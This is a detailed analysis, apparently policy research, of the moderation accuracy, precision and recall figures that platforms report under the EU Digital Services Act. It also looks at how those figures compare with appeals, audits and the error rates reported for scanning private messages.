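It seems more likely that the numerator and denominator don't match. For example, YouTube might have counted only the removals that one group of classifiers made without human involvement, and divided them by violations of every kind. Or its software might mostly send items to reviewers and seldom remove anything alone. In that case, recall for what the template calls "automatically removed content" would be low even if the software detected many violations. The 15 million in the calculation above would then be far too high.

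Recall for ads was 0.9996, which is just as suspicious for being so high. The ads figures imply that 59% of the tested ads broke the rules, so YouTube presumably did not draw them at random from all submitted ads. Trujillo and colleagues say only that the contrast raises questions about comparability and interpretation. Still, it was helpful that YouTube separated ads from user content, because a pooled recall would have hidden one of the strangest numbers in this round of reports.

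### What TikTok seems to have counted

TikTok's recall in the template, 0.938, is likely the share of violating content that it handled by automation alone. The trade news site Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems "actioned 93.8% of all violating content without human review" in the second half of 2025. The site also quotes the company as saying that 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", which is its precision.

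TikTok's 93.8% is probably the share of the violations it acted on that software handled alone, because "all violating content" can hardly include violations that TikTok never found. That share measures how much of the work the company has automated, and it can differ greatly from recall.

If 1,000 TikTok videos violate the rules, and software removes 470, reviewers remove 31 and nobody finds the other 499, then software accounts for 93.8% of the removals (470 of 501) but catches only 47% of the violations.

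The consistency check supports this reading. TikTok's three figures imply a test set in which 96% of the items were violations and only about 1.4% were permitted posts that the system had correctly left alone. The implied false positive rate is around 60%, and at least 40% after allowing for rounding. No platform could run a filter that removed half of all permitted videos. The test set makes sense only if TikTok drew it largely from items that its software or staff had already acted on, which would leave few permitted items that the software had ignored.

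If TikTok calculates recall this way, the figure rises whenever the company transfers work from reviewers to software, even if the software catches nothing new. In the example, the company could dismiss the reviewers who found the 31 videos, leave those videos online and report a recall of 100%.

### X, Pinterest and LinkedIn

X reported the highest precision of all and the highest recall for user content. Its figures could have come from a single test set, but only if three quarters of the items in that set were violations and the false positive rate was about 0.6%.

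Precision depends heavily on which items are tested, so a figure from such a set would not carry over to the live platform. If the system screened 1,000,000 posts with the same error rates, and 1,000 of them broke the rules, it would catch 987 violations and wrongly flag about 5,900 permitted posts. Its precision would be 14% instead of 99.8%. This does not mean that most of X's removals are mistakes, because the permitted items in a test set are often borderline cases, and a system will do better on ordinary posts. X may also have measured precision on real removals and recall on something else.

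Outside evidence suggests that X's recall doesn't describe everything people post. Tonneau and colleagues followed hateful tweets from September 2022 and found that Twitter's software and staff together had removed at most about a fifth of them. The platform's systems have changed since then, and hate speech is an unusually hard category, but a rise from at most 20% to nearly 99% would still be very surprising, particularly at a company that had not made stricter moderation its aim.

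The mix of violations probably explains part of the difference. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that illegal and dangerous products, scams and fake accounts made up 90–93% of the moderation decisions on X and LinkedIn. If X's system is very good at recognising fake accounts, X could report very high overall recall even if the system misses most hate speech.

Pinterest's implied share of 74% is less surprising because the company deliberately balanced its test set for adult content. LinkedIn's implied share of 7% is still high for ordinary posts. LinkedIn may have sampled items that users or software had already flagged, or the platform may have many fake accounts.

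### Snapchat's impossible combination

Snapchat's reported accuracy of 0.84, precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.95 cannot all come from the same test set. In a test set with 1,000 violating items, a recall of 0.95 means the system catches 950 and misses 50. A precision of 0.94 means it also wrongly flags about 61 permitted items. Accuracy across these 1,061 items is 950 / 1,061, or just under 0.90, and every permitted item the system correctly left alone would raise it. Rounding is much too small to explain the difference from 0.84.

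Averaging over several classifiers could explain the combination, but only if Snap, the company that owns Snapchat, averaged the three measures in different ways. For any one classifier, accuracy is never lower than precision plus recall minus one, because:

- Wrong flags are at most as large a share of all items as they are of flagged items, which is 1 − precision.
- Misses are at most as large a share of all items as they are of violating items, which is 1 − recall.

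The same limit applies to averages, provided that each classifier has the same weight in all three. For Snapchat, the limit is 0.94 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.89. To get an average accuracy of 0.84, the company would have to weight the measures differently, for example by taking a plain average of accuracy but weighting precision and recall by the number of items each classifier handled. A bad classifier that removed very little would then lower average accuracy but barely change the other two averages.

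An ordinary mistake is also possible. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) came out on 1 April, about a month after the original. Snap kept the first version online, as the rules require, but the page listing both versions does not say what changed. Anyone quoting the 0.84 should check which version it comes from.

### Items that are hard to compare

The companies' figures would cover quite different kinds of moderation even if every company had drawn a random sample and used the same formulas. According to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X mostly suspend users (53–92% of their decisions). Pinterest and TikTok most often limit how widely content appears, and YouTube removes content in 89% of its decisions. A "violating item" may therefore be a fake account on one platform and a video on another.

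These differences affect how hard the task is and how much harm a mistake does. Wrongly removing an account harms the user much more than wrongly limiting a post's reach, but each counts as one false positive.

Readers often cannot tell what kind of rule the software was enforcing. The Danish study found that Snapchat placed 91% of its own-initiative decisions in a vague "other" category, Facebook 70% and Instagram 49%. Together, the eight platforms placed about 240 million decisions in that category in six months. Readers may therefore be unable to detect a weak classifier when a platform reports an overall precision of 0.96.

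### Languages, countries or neither

Even the four platforms that reported the three measures by language did not all cover the 24 official ones.

| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy, precision and recall |
|---|---|
| Facebook | All 24 languages |
| Instagram | All 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat | By country |
| TikTok | By country |
| YouTube | By country |
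| Pinterest | None |

Trujillo and colleagues give inconsistent accounts of LinkedIn's reporting. In their main analysis, they say it reported figures for 22 languages and that its interface supports only 15 of the EU's languages. In their later assessment of the company, they criticise it for reporting by country. The first account is probably right, because it gives a specific number of languages and because they say elsewhere that three platforms reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube already account for those three.

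Snap said it gave figures by country as a substitute for figures by language because it does not generally track the language of content, and for some types of content it can't. This is reasonable for an app on which people mostly exchange pictures and short videos. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that Pinterest left out the language breakdown for a similar reason, since its content is mainly visual.

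Country figures can show some of what the language rule is meant to show. If a classifier is bad at Hungarian, the figures for Hungary will probably be bad too. But they would not isolate a weakness in Dutch, which people use in both Belgium and the Netherlands, or in the Swedish spoken in Finland. English posts are common everywhere and would make the results look better in countries whose own languages the software handles poorly. Country figures also can't be used to compare Facebook or X with TikTok or YouTube language by language, which was the purpose of a common format.

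X's omission is harder to excuse. It evidently can sort content by language, since it did so for seven, but it reported nothing for the other 17. Automated moderation probably struggles most with small languages, because developers have less text to train it on.

Even with full coverage, a platform may have few people who can judge the samples in some languages. Facebook and Instagram together listed 2,961 moderators who spoke Spanish, three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese, according to the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati. If Meta relies on the same people to recheck its software, the accuracy figures for Maltese on both platforms depend on one person's judgment. Meta could be using other staff or translations instead, but either would introduce its own errors. Without a sample size or an account of who did the checking, a figure for Maltese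 is of very little use, even though it complies with the template, unlike the blank spaces in other companies' files.

### Automation in the EU database

The template's three measures concern automated moderation, so readers need to know which decisions a company counts as automated. The DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since September 2023, is a second source on this. Platforms must send it a "statement of reasons" for each restriction they impose. Each statement records whether software detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. The eight platforms sent about 630 million statements for the second half of 2025.

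The two sources should roughly agree on how much the platforms automate. Trujillo and colleagues found that for several of them they don't:

- **Facebook and Instagram** described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but they did not mark a single one of their 237 million statements as fully automated.
- **Pinterest** reported very high levels of moderation by software alone. In the database, it marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated, following detection by people.
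- **X** marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although almost every decision came on the day the content appeared. The researchers consider this implausible. X also sends statements only about illegal content, so the database has no trace of the 20.9 million actions that X reported taking on its own initiative under its terms.
- **LinkedIn and YouTube** claimed far more automation in their reports than in their statements.

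YouTube's ads are a particularly clear case. The number of own-initiative actions in the report is within 2% of the number in the database, so the two sources seem to cover the same decisions. But the shares involving automation differ by 1.5 on Cohen's h, a scale for differences between proportions that runs from 0 to about 3.14. For example, a platform that automated all its decisions would differ by 1.5 from one that automated 54% of them.

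The two sets of figures agreed better for TikTok, which marked 91% of its statements as fully automated, and for Snapchat. Facebook's figures also agreed fairly well when the researchers combined full and partial automation, which suggests that Meta's two sets differ mainly in how they label decisions involving both people and software.

Pinterest may have the same difficulty. Suppose a reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, and software then finds and restricts 10,000 copies by hash matching. Pinterest could describe those 10,000 decisions as automated, because no person looked at the copies, or as partly human, because a person judged the original. Software finding and restricting old copies could also explain two other oddities in Pinterest's data. Pinterest sent about two statements per monthly user, twice as many as TikTok, which had the next highest rate, and its median decision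 came 372 days after someone posted the content.

The choice of label directly affects the published measures. Copies of known images are much easier to recognise than new violations, so they raise Pinterest's precision if it counts them as automated removals. If it doesn't, its precision of 0.96 describes a much smaller and harder group of decisions. Trujillo and colleagues can't tell from the data which source is more accurate, or whether the discrepancies come from errors, separate reporting teams or different readings of the rules. They recommend that the Commission define full, partial and no automation more explicitly.

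They also recommend that software check every report against the template before publication. This would have caught the many wrong country codes and missing fields. The software could easily run the consistency check above too, and would then have sent back Snapchat's figures with a request for an explanation.

Outsiders can't use the database to check whether the removals were correct, because it contains information about each decision but not the content itself. It also has no information about violations that a platform left up. At best, it can show how many decisions a precision figure should cover.

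### The reports for January to June 2026

The European Commission lists second-round reports, from August 2026, for most of the large services. Both comparative studies used here cover only the first round.

Social Media Today (2026) reported that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that software made 94.1% of these removals without human review. A year earlier, in its last report before the template, TikTok (2025) counted around 27.8 million removals. Its user numbers grew by only about 12% over that time, from 169 million to 189 million. Better detection may explain some of the increase in removals, but the template also changed how companies count, so the two totals may not be comparable.

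The automated share was almost unchanged from 93.8% in the previous six months. If TikTok still treats this share as its recall, the new recall would be about 0.94. TikTok reported 3,738 EU moderation staff, 64 more than in the previous report but 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. A company with fewer reviewers finds fewer of the violations its software misses, and under the method TikTok appears to use, this makes recall look better.

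Meta's voluntary precision figures for the same period are global, so they don't show whether precision in the EU rose or fell from the 0.96 and 0.97 in the first EU reports.

The reports should be most easily used to track one company over time, because its results are comparable from one report to the next if its method stays the same, even if they can't be compared with other companies' results. This works only if the company states what it tested and says when it changes the test. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission met the very large platforms and national regulators to discuss both the database and the reports, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation* (2026).

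## Checking the reports against appeals and audits

The companies that published the figures in the previous section also chose the test sets and the people who judged them. An outsider who doubts a figure can check it against official records of the decisions that platforms reversed after users complained, and against the yearly audits that the Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. The complaint records are more useful than they first appear, but the audits have so far helped less than one might expect.

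### Why reversals do not give an error rate

Under the DSA, users can challenge a moderation decision through the platform's own complaint system. They had contested 165 million decisions by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

The 30% covers only the decisions that users contested, so it is not the error rate for all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users contest 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those, or 15,000. Even if the platform judged every complaint correctly, nobody has rechecked the other 950,000 removals. The true error rate could be anything from 1.5%, if all of those were right, to 96.5%, if all of them were wrong.

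Users who complain are also not a random sample. A spammer who loses one of a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal, so contested removals may be wrong more often than the rest. The Commission's total combines all platforms and came without the number of decisions that users could have contested, so it can't be used to calculate any platform's error rate.

The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. The Commission has preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge decisions effectively, according to the technology law society SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). If that finding stands, a low number of reversals at Meta would be weak evidence of good moderation.

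Readers also need to know the denominator of a company's reversal rate. In *From Reports to Reality*, a study of Instagram's DSA documents, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) note that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%. If that is a share of all automated removals, at least 8.4% of them were probably wrong. If it is a share of contested removals, it has the same problem as the Commission's 30%.

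### Outside dispute bodies

Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21 of the Act, though its decisions do not bind the platform. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

These cases are even less representative than internal complaints, because few users know the bodies exist. One of them, the Appeals Centre Europe, called the bodies "Europe's best-kept-secret". Between November 2024 and August 2025, it received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which just over 3,300 were within its scope, and issued about 1,500 decisions, according to the news report *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The caseload also depends on the platforms. YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards that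 YouTube needed before sharing user data. X (2025), replying to its auditor, recorded no out-of-court disputes over about ten months.

Agarwal and colleagues treat the 52% as evidence about decisions that a platform upheld and should have reversed, so it still suggests that platforms' own reversals leave out some real mistakes. It can't show the opposite error, reversing a correct removal, because a user who has won has nothing left to dispute.

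### A minimum for wrongful removals

Reversals can't estimate the error rate, but they can set a minimum for it. Each reversal is a removal that the platform itself has conceded was wrong, so the number of wrongful removals must be at least as large as the number of sound reversals. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write this as:

Error rate ≥ (1 − e) × R / D

D is the number of removals, R is the number of those that the platform reversed, and e is the share of reversals made for reasons other than error, such as goodwill or new evidence from the user.

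In their example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000. If all the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. If the platform had set itself an error limit of 3%, or 30,000 wrongful removals, it exceeded that limit unless at least 17,000 of the reversals (36.2%) were themselves mistaken. The platform would find that awkward to argue, since it granted those appeals.

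The minimum is valid even if the people who complain are unrepresentative, which is the usual objection to complaint data. If few people complain, R is small and the minimum is low. For the same reason, nobody has to wait for the end of the complaint period, which lasts at least six months under the DSA. A platform heading for 47,000 reversals would pass 30,000 once about 64% of them had come in, and one heading for 150,000 would pass it at 20%.

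The minimum does depend on careful bookkeeping:

- Every reversal must belong to one of the removals in D. If a company counts reversals by the month in which it grants them, some will belong to earlier removals.
- The second reviewer must apply the same rules to the same evidence. A platform that restores posts whenever it is in doubt will reverse some removals that were correct.
- The count must exclude posts that the company restored in bulk, for instance after it withdrew a faulty classifier, unless those removals are in D too.

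Agarwal and colleagues expect mismatched records to be the most likely explanation when a company appears to have broken its limit. Finding a mismatch would also be useful, because a company that can't match its reversals to its removals can't be sure what its published precision figure measures.

A low number of reversals does not show that a system is accurate. A company can reduce the number by rejecting more complaints, and if users can contest only 2% of removals, reversals can never show an error rate above 2%. Reviewers who share the software's misreading of a rule will also uphold its mistakes. The method can therefore reveal that a system is inaccurate, but it can't confirm that one is accurate. It also needs a declared limit to compare with the minimum error rate, and the DSA does not require companies to declare one. The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors did not test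 the method on any platform's records, including their employer's.

### A maximum for recall

User reports can cap recall in much the same way. If a platform leaves a post up, and then removes it after a user reports it, the platform has confirmed that it missed a violation. With T correct removals and C confirmed misses:

Recall ≤ T / (T + C)

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of 1,000,000 removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was correct, recall is at most 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. Subtracting the 47,000 reversals from the number of removals lowers the maximum to 87.2%. A company that claimed 95% recall on these numbers would have to show that more than 62% of the confirmed misses were not misses.

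Recall cannot reach 95% if confirmed misses exceed about 5.3% of removals. This check works even if users don't report every miss, because each additional confirmed miss can only lower the highest possible recall.

The weak point is T, which must include every correct removal of the relevant kind of content. Platforms usually run several removal systems at once, and leaving one out of the count makes the platform look worse than it is. In the example, if a second system had removed another 500,000 violating posts that the count left out, the cap would be 91.5% instead of 87.7%. An outsider using this method therefore needs a list of all the systems that remove such content.

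The same arithmetic can be used to test one of the recall figures in the EU reports. X reported a recall of 98.65% and about 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms. Even if all of those were correct automated decisions, roughly 290,000 confirmed misses over the same six months would rule out that recall for the platform as a whole. X presumably knows how many violations it acted on only after someone reported them. The template already requires companies to count some of these, namely the actions they take on notices of illegal content, but users also report many posts that only break a platform's rules.

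### Comparing reversals with a company's own sample

If a company declares no limit, an outsider might compare its reversals with its published precision. Suppose the company rechecks a random sample of 2,000 of its 1,000,000 removals and finds that 3% were wrong. Allowing for sampling error, the true share could be as high as about 3.8%, or 38,000 removals. If the company has also reversed 47,000 removals, its reversal count conflicts with its published precision.

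Agarwal and colleagues show that this comparison tests the accuracy of the measurement, not the moderation itself. There were at least 47,000 wrongful removals, so the sample's upper limit of 38,000 must be too low. A properly drawn sample with a 95% confidence interval gives an upper limit that is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so an error in the sample, the reviewers' judgments or the complaint records is a likelier explanation than chance.

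If the moderation gets much worse and 200,000 of the 1,000,000 removals are wrong, a sound sample will show an error rate of about 20%, with an upper limit of about 22%, or 220,000 removals. Correct reversals can't exceed the 200,000 mistakes, so they stay below that limit. The comparison therefore won't reveal a problem, however inaccurate the moderation is, as long as the company measures it honestly.

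Meta's researchers present this as a negative result, and it is one for a company that wants to monitor its own moderation. The comparison is more useful to outsiders because it tests whether they can trust the published precision. In practice, though, readers usually can't work out the upper limit because the EU template does not require a margin of error. Checking many languages also raises the risk of a false alarm, and for a company that reports 24, the probability of at least one could be as high as 46%.

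### What auditors concluded

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give auditors access to its data and premises, an advantage other outsiders lack. For each obligation, the auditors conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

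The second round of audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. The accounting firm KPMG compared the audits in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). The table gives the results for the two provisions that contain the accuracy requirements.

| Conclusion | Article 15(1) | Article 42(2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | 43% | 43% |
| **Positive with comments** | 30% | 33% |
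| **Negative** | 22% | 14% |
| **No conclusion** | 4% | 10% |
| **Negative in the first round** | 31% | 31% |

Auditors generally reach one conclusion for all of Article 15(1), which also covers government orders, user notices and complaints, so their conclusions don't assess the accuracy figures separately. KPMG attributes the negative conclusions mainly to other faults, such as restrictions that companies had not sorted into categories.

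Some auditors noticed that accuracy and error rates were missing, but recorded this in comments on positive conclusions. A company could therefore omit the figures that Article 15(1)(e) requires and still be found to comply "in all material respects". Under Article 42(2), auditors also noted that some services had not broken down their accuracy indicators by language.

By KPMG's count, fewer than half of the services received an unqualified positive conclusion on either provision. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it is not neutral, but the result is unflattering enough to be credible.

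### What auditors tested

In its audit of X, the accounting firm BDO reached a positive conclusion after limited checks. Its report, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025 and lists eleven steps for Article 15(1). In the first, BDO asked X whether it had published a clear and accessible report. In the other ten, BDO checked the website and the published report for the required information. One step covers the use of automated tools, but none mentions accuracy or error rates.

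For Article 42(2), BDO confirmed that the accuracy indicators "were published for each official language of the Member States" and again concluded positively. Anyone could have checked this online. BDO does not describe rechecking a sample of removals, recalculating a figure or asking how X had produced one. X's next report, the first in the common template, gave the three measures for only seven of the 24 languages.

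The audit criteria help to explain this. X was responsible for interpreting the obligations and developing benchmarks where the law left room. The criteria for Article 15(1) define "machine readable" but not "accuracy", which leaves an auditor little basis for concluding that a company's figure is wrong. Elsewhere, the audit defines "undue delay" in confirming receipt of a notice as more than seven days. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, had already found that platforms set some of their own benchmarks in the first round of audits.

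The methods also come from financial auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It covered the rules on recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors, but not transparency reports. The auditors had followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that allows them to inspect documents, question staff, seek confirmation from third parties, and watch procedures or repeat them themselves.

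To test an accuracy figure, an auditor would need to carry out the procedure again. The auditor could draw 500 removals at random, have independent reviewers judge them and compare the result with the published precision. This would be cheap for a company of X's size. Checking recall would cost much more, for the reasons given earlier, but an auditor could at least find out which items the company had tested. BDO's steps for Article 15(1) consist only of inspection and inquiry.

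Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, wrote a relatively critical report and gave negative opinions even in areas that the European Commission was already investigating. X then switched to BDO, while the other companies kept their auditors, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, but it could discourage other auditors from writing critical reports.

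None of these audits tested the figures in the common template. BDO's audit period ended on 30 June 2025, the day before companies began collecting data for the template, and Google's ended a month earlier.

### How companies answered

Companies must respond in writing when auditors recommend changes. X did not have to respond on accuracy because BDO had made no recommendations about it. Google's auditor, EY, gave YouTube, Google Play and Google Shopping a "positive with comments" on Article 42(2) and recommended that they include figures by official language in future reports. Google replied in its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) that the three services "will consider" remedial measures "to the extent necessary and appropriate".

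EY's audit had identified the missing breakdown by language and set a deadline of 27 February 2026 for fixing it, when the first reports in the new template were due. YouTube's report still gave its accuracy, precision and recall by country, although the law requires them by language.

The tolerance for error in Google's audit is also too generous for figures of this kind. EY would reach a negative conclusion if it found an actual or projected error of more than 5%, or if a control had worked for less than 95% of the period. EY applied this threshold to many kinds of obligations. It may be reasonable for a count of user notices, but if an auditor applied it to precision, a reported 0.96 could pass even if the true value was about 0.91, which would mean more than twice as many mistaken removals as reported.

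### Instagram's records compared

Outsiders can check whether a company's documents agree with one another even when they can't recheck its decisions. Sekwenz and colleagues did this for Instagram's first four DSA transparency reports. They compared subtotals with totals in each report, compared the reports with the DSA Transparency Database, and followed the figures from one report to the next.

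In the first report, Instagram counted 76.3 million content removals, but the categories it listed added up to only 4.9 million. The other 71.4 million, or 94%, appeared only in a total that included "other violations". Much of this was probably spam. Instagram added a spam category in its second report and put 29.6 million removals in it. By the fourth report, less than 3% of removals were missing from the listed categories.

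The number of accounts that Instagram terminated also differed between its reports and the database.

| Instagram report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.5 million | 0.1 million | −99% |
| Second | 15.4 million | 9.0 million | −41% |
| Third | 18.0 million | 12.6 million | −30% |
| Fourth | 18.5 million | 23.7 million | +28% |

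The first gap means little, because the database opened only in late September 2023. The later gaps are harder to dismiss, especially since the database went from showing fewer terminations than the reports to showing more. The gaps may come from different definitions, because Instagram counted "account terminations" in its reports but used "account restrictions" in the database.

Total content removals also fell by 51%, 67% and 44% from one report to the next, and Instagram did not explain why. Better behaviour by users, a narrower policy, higher thresholds or a new way of counting could each cause such a fall, and each would affect error rates differently.

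Calculating the minimum error rate described above requires a reliable count of removals to divide by. If two official records of the same company's decisions differ by 30%, an outsider can't be sure which one to use. Comparing the totals can't prove whether Instagram's moderation decisions were right, because even an accurate count can include wrong decisions.

### Tests from outside

Independent researchers can check for misses more easily than for false positives, because they can see the posts a platform has left up but not the ones it has removed. To study removals, they need posts collected before the platform acted, such as the set Tonneau and colleagues used to put an upper limit on Twitter's recall for hate speech.

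Even a copy like this helps less with measuring precision, because researchers can identify permitted posts that have vanished but can't tell whether the platform or the users deleted them. An auditor could check the platform's logs to find out.

Solarova and colleagues recommend another approach, algorithmic auditing, in which researchers create accounts that imitate users, feed a system controlled inputs and record how it responds. They cite one such test of the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok said they had "commented on similar videos". The test concerned recommendations, not moderation, but it revealed a false explanation that an auditor who only read TikTok's documentation would probably have accepted.

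Researchers could adapt the method to look for false positives by posting permitted material that software is likely to misread, such as news reports about violence or quotations of slurs, and counting how much of it the platform removes. This could show whether the software treats the same sentence differently in Hungarian and in English. It would not measure the platform's false positive rate, because the posts would be much harder than average to classify. Testing for misses would be more troublesome, since researchers would have to post material that breaks the rules.

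Most outside tests depend on data that platforms can restrict. According to SCL, the Commission also found in its 2025 preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made it burdensome for researchers to request public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data.

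## Error rates for scanning private messages in the EU

Only the participants and the service can see private messages, so outsiders can't test how accurately they are scanned, and the public depends almost entirely on what companies report. EU law lets messaging and email services scan for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which an adult solicits a child for sexual purposes. Companies that do so must publish a yearly report that includes "the numbers and ratios of errors (false positives)" of their tools.

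A false positive can do much more harm when scanning private messages than on a social network. The company may close the user's account and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US organisation that forwards reports to national authorities. Failing to detect abuse can be even worse if it leaves a child in contact with an abuser.

### How the rules lapsed and returned

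The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since December 2020 it has covered messaging and web-based email. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 created a temporary exception for companies that choose to scan messages. Legislators extended the exception once, until 3 April 2026, and it lapsed after the European Parliament rejected a further extension in March 2026.

The chat-scanning regime returned in July 2026 as a new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. The official text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that the 2021 regulation "has expired", although Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) described the new law as an extension. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published the new regulation on 28 July,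 and it applies from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028.

Rejecting the text at second reading required an absolute majority of all members, or 360 votes. The text survived because only 314 members voted to reject it, with 276 against rejection, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), an account by a European network of digital rights groups. Enough members did vote to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the participants can read.

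Companies must still report their error rates and use tools that "limit to the maximum extent possible the rate of errors". The regulation specifies no maximum error rate, and the accuracy rules that the UK regulator Ofcom sets for similar tools don't apply in the EU. A person must confirm suspected new material and grooming before a company reports them, but the company can report a hash match to known material without anyone looking at the match first.

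Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue taking voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). But the new reporting duty covers only scanning under the new regulation, so companies may never publish error figures for anything they scanned during the lapse, between 4 April and 30 July 2026.

### The formula in the standard form

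For the 2021 regulation, the Commission prescribed a standard form and, unlike in its template for the Digital Services Act, a formula. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024), each company enters three counts:

- A, the number of items that the tool flagged
- B, the number of flagged items that a human reviewer rejected
- C, the number of flagged items that a human reviewed

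Companies calculate the error rate separately for known child sexual abuse material, new material and grooming, and they should also specify it for each technology. If people review everything the tool flags, the error rate is the share of flagged items that were flagged wrongly, or one minus precision. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless items that the tool flags.

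The formula goes wrong when people review only some of the flagged items, because it counts the unchecked ones as correct. If a tool flags 1,000 items and reviewers check 100 and reject 5, the error rate on the form is 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%, even though reviewers rejected 5% of the items they checked. If they chose the 100 at random, the best estimate is that about 50 of the 1,000 flags were wrong, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 113.

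A company can therefore lower its reported error rate by reviewing fewer items. If reviewers checked 20 items instead of 100, they would find one mistake on average, and the rate would drop to 0.1%. If they checked none, it would be 0%. The problem is likely to be greatest for known material, because companies must have a person confirm the other two kinds before reporting them.

Readers can correct for this by dividing B by C, which is also on the form. In the example, that gives 5%. Including C is an advantage over the DSA template, which has no field for sample size. But B / C is a fair estimate for all flagged items only if the company picked the reviewed ones at random. The estimate would be too high if the company sent reviewers its most doubtful matches, and too low if it sent them only a few clear ones.

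Some of the counts are also odd. For grooming, companies count accounts instead of messages, including those flagged as the child's as well as the adult's, so a single misread conversation could add two errors. For known material, B covers flagged items that are "not known CSAM upon human review" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Under a literal reading, a picture that is abuse material but not the one in the database counts as an error, even though the tool was right to flag it.

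### No field for misses

Companies don't have to report how much abuse their tools miss. The regulation refers only to false positives, and the form has no field for false negatives or recall, although a company could volunteer them under "Other relevant findings". A company that raises its threshold for flagging messages will usually report a lower error rate, without having to disclose how many more grooming conversations its tool misses.

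At least one company, Google, has some of the missing information. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which assesses how the 2021 regulation worked, states that Google monitors its tools for both precision and recall.

Regulators have good reason not to demand recall, the share of abuse material that a tool detects, in the usual way. Reviewers would have to estimate it by reading a random sample of private messages that no tool had flagged, which is a serious intrusion for very little information. Microsoft identified abuse material in 0.00027% of the items it processed, or 2.7 per million. Even if its tools had missed as many items as they found, reviewers would have to look at several hundred thousand private items to expect to find one that the tools had missed.

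For known material, a company could instead run its tool on a collection held by an organisation that may lawfully keep such images, including cropped, rotated and compressed copies, and report the share the tool recognised. This would show whether the tool fails on edited images, though it wouldn't measure recall on live messages. New material and grooming are harder to test for, because a test collection can contain only cases that somebody has already found.

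### What the companies reported

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo filed reports for 2023 and 2024, but none used the standard form. The European Commission collected their error ratios in one table and showed how each was calculated.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, divided by all flagged items |
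| **LinkedIn** | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed, divided by appeals |
| **Meta** | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored or account actions reversed, divided by items acted on |
| **Microsoft** | None | None | Insufficient data, according to the company |
| **Yubo** | 20% | 13% | Share of cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action |

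Meta's figures look far better than Yubo's, but the companies' figures measure different things and can't support a ranking. Yubo's figures cover only new material and grooming, which software has to recognise without an earlier copy for comparison. Google's cover only hash matching. Meta's combine all its technologies and depend on users to complain.

How a company calculates its error rate affects the result at least as much as the tool it uses. The companies also had to report complaints and their outcomes, so readers can recalculate some of the ratios using another company's method. The companies reported the figures in bold, and the rest are calculations from the published counts.

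| Company and year | Rejected by reviewers / flagged | Reversed / acted on | Reversed / complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 | **1.14%** | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | **0.54%** | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| Meta, 2023 | Not reported | **0.32%** | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | Not reported | **0.12%** | 2.3% |
| Yubo, 2023 | **20%** | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Yubo, 2024 | **13%** | 0% | 0% |

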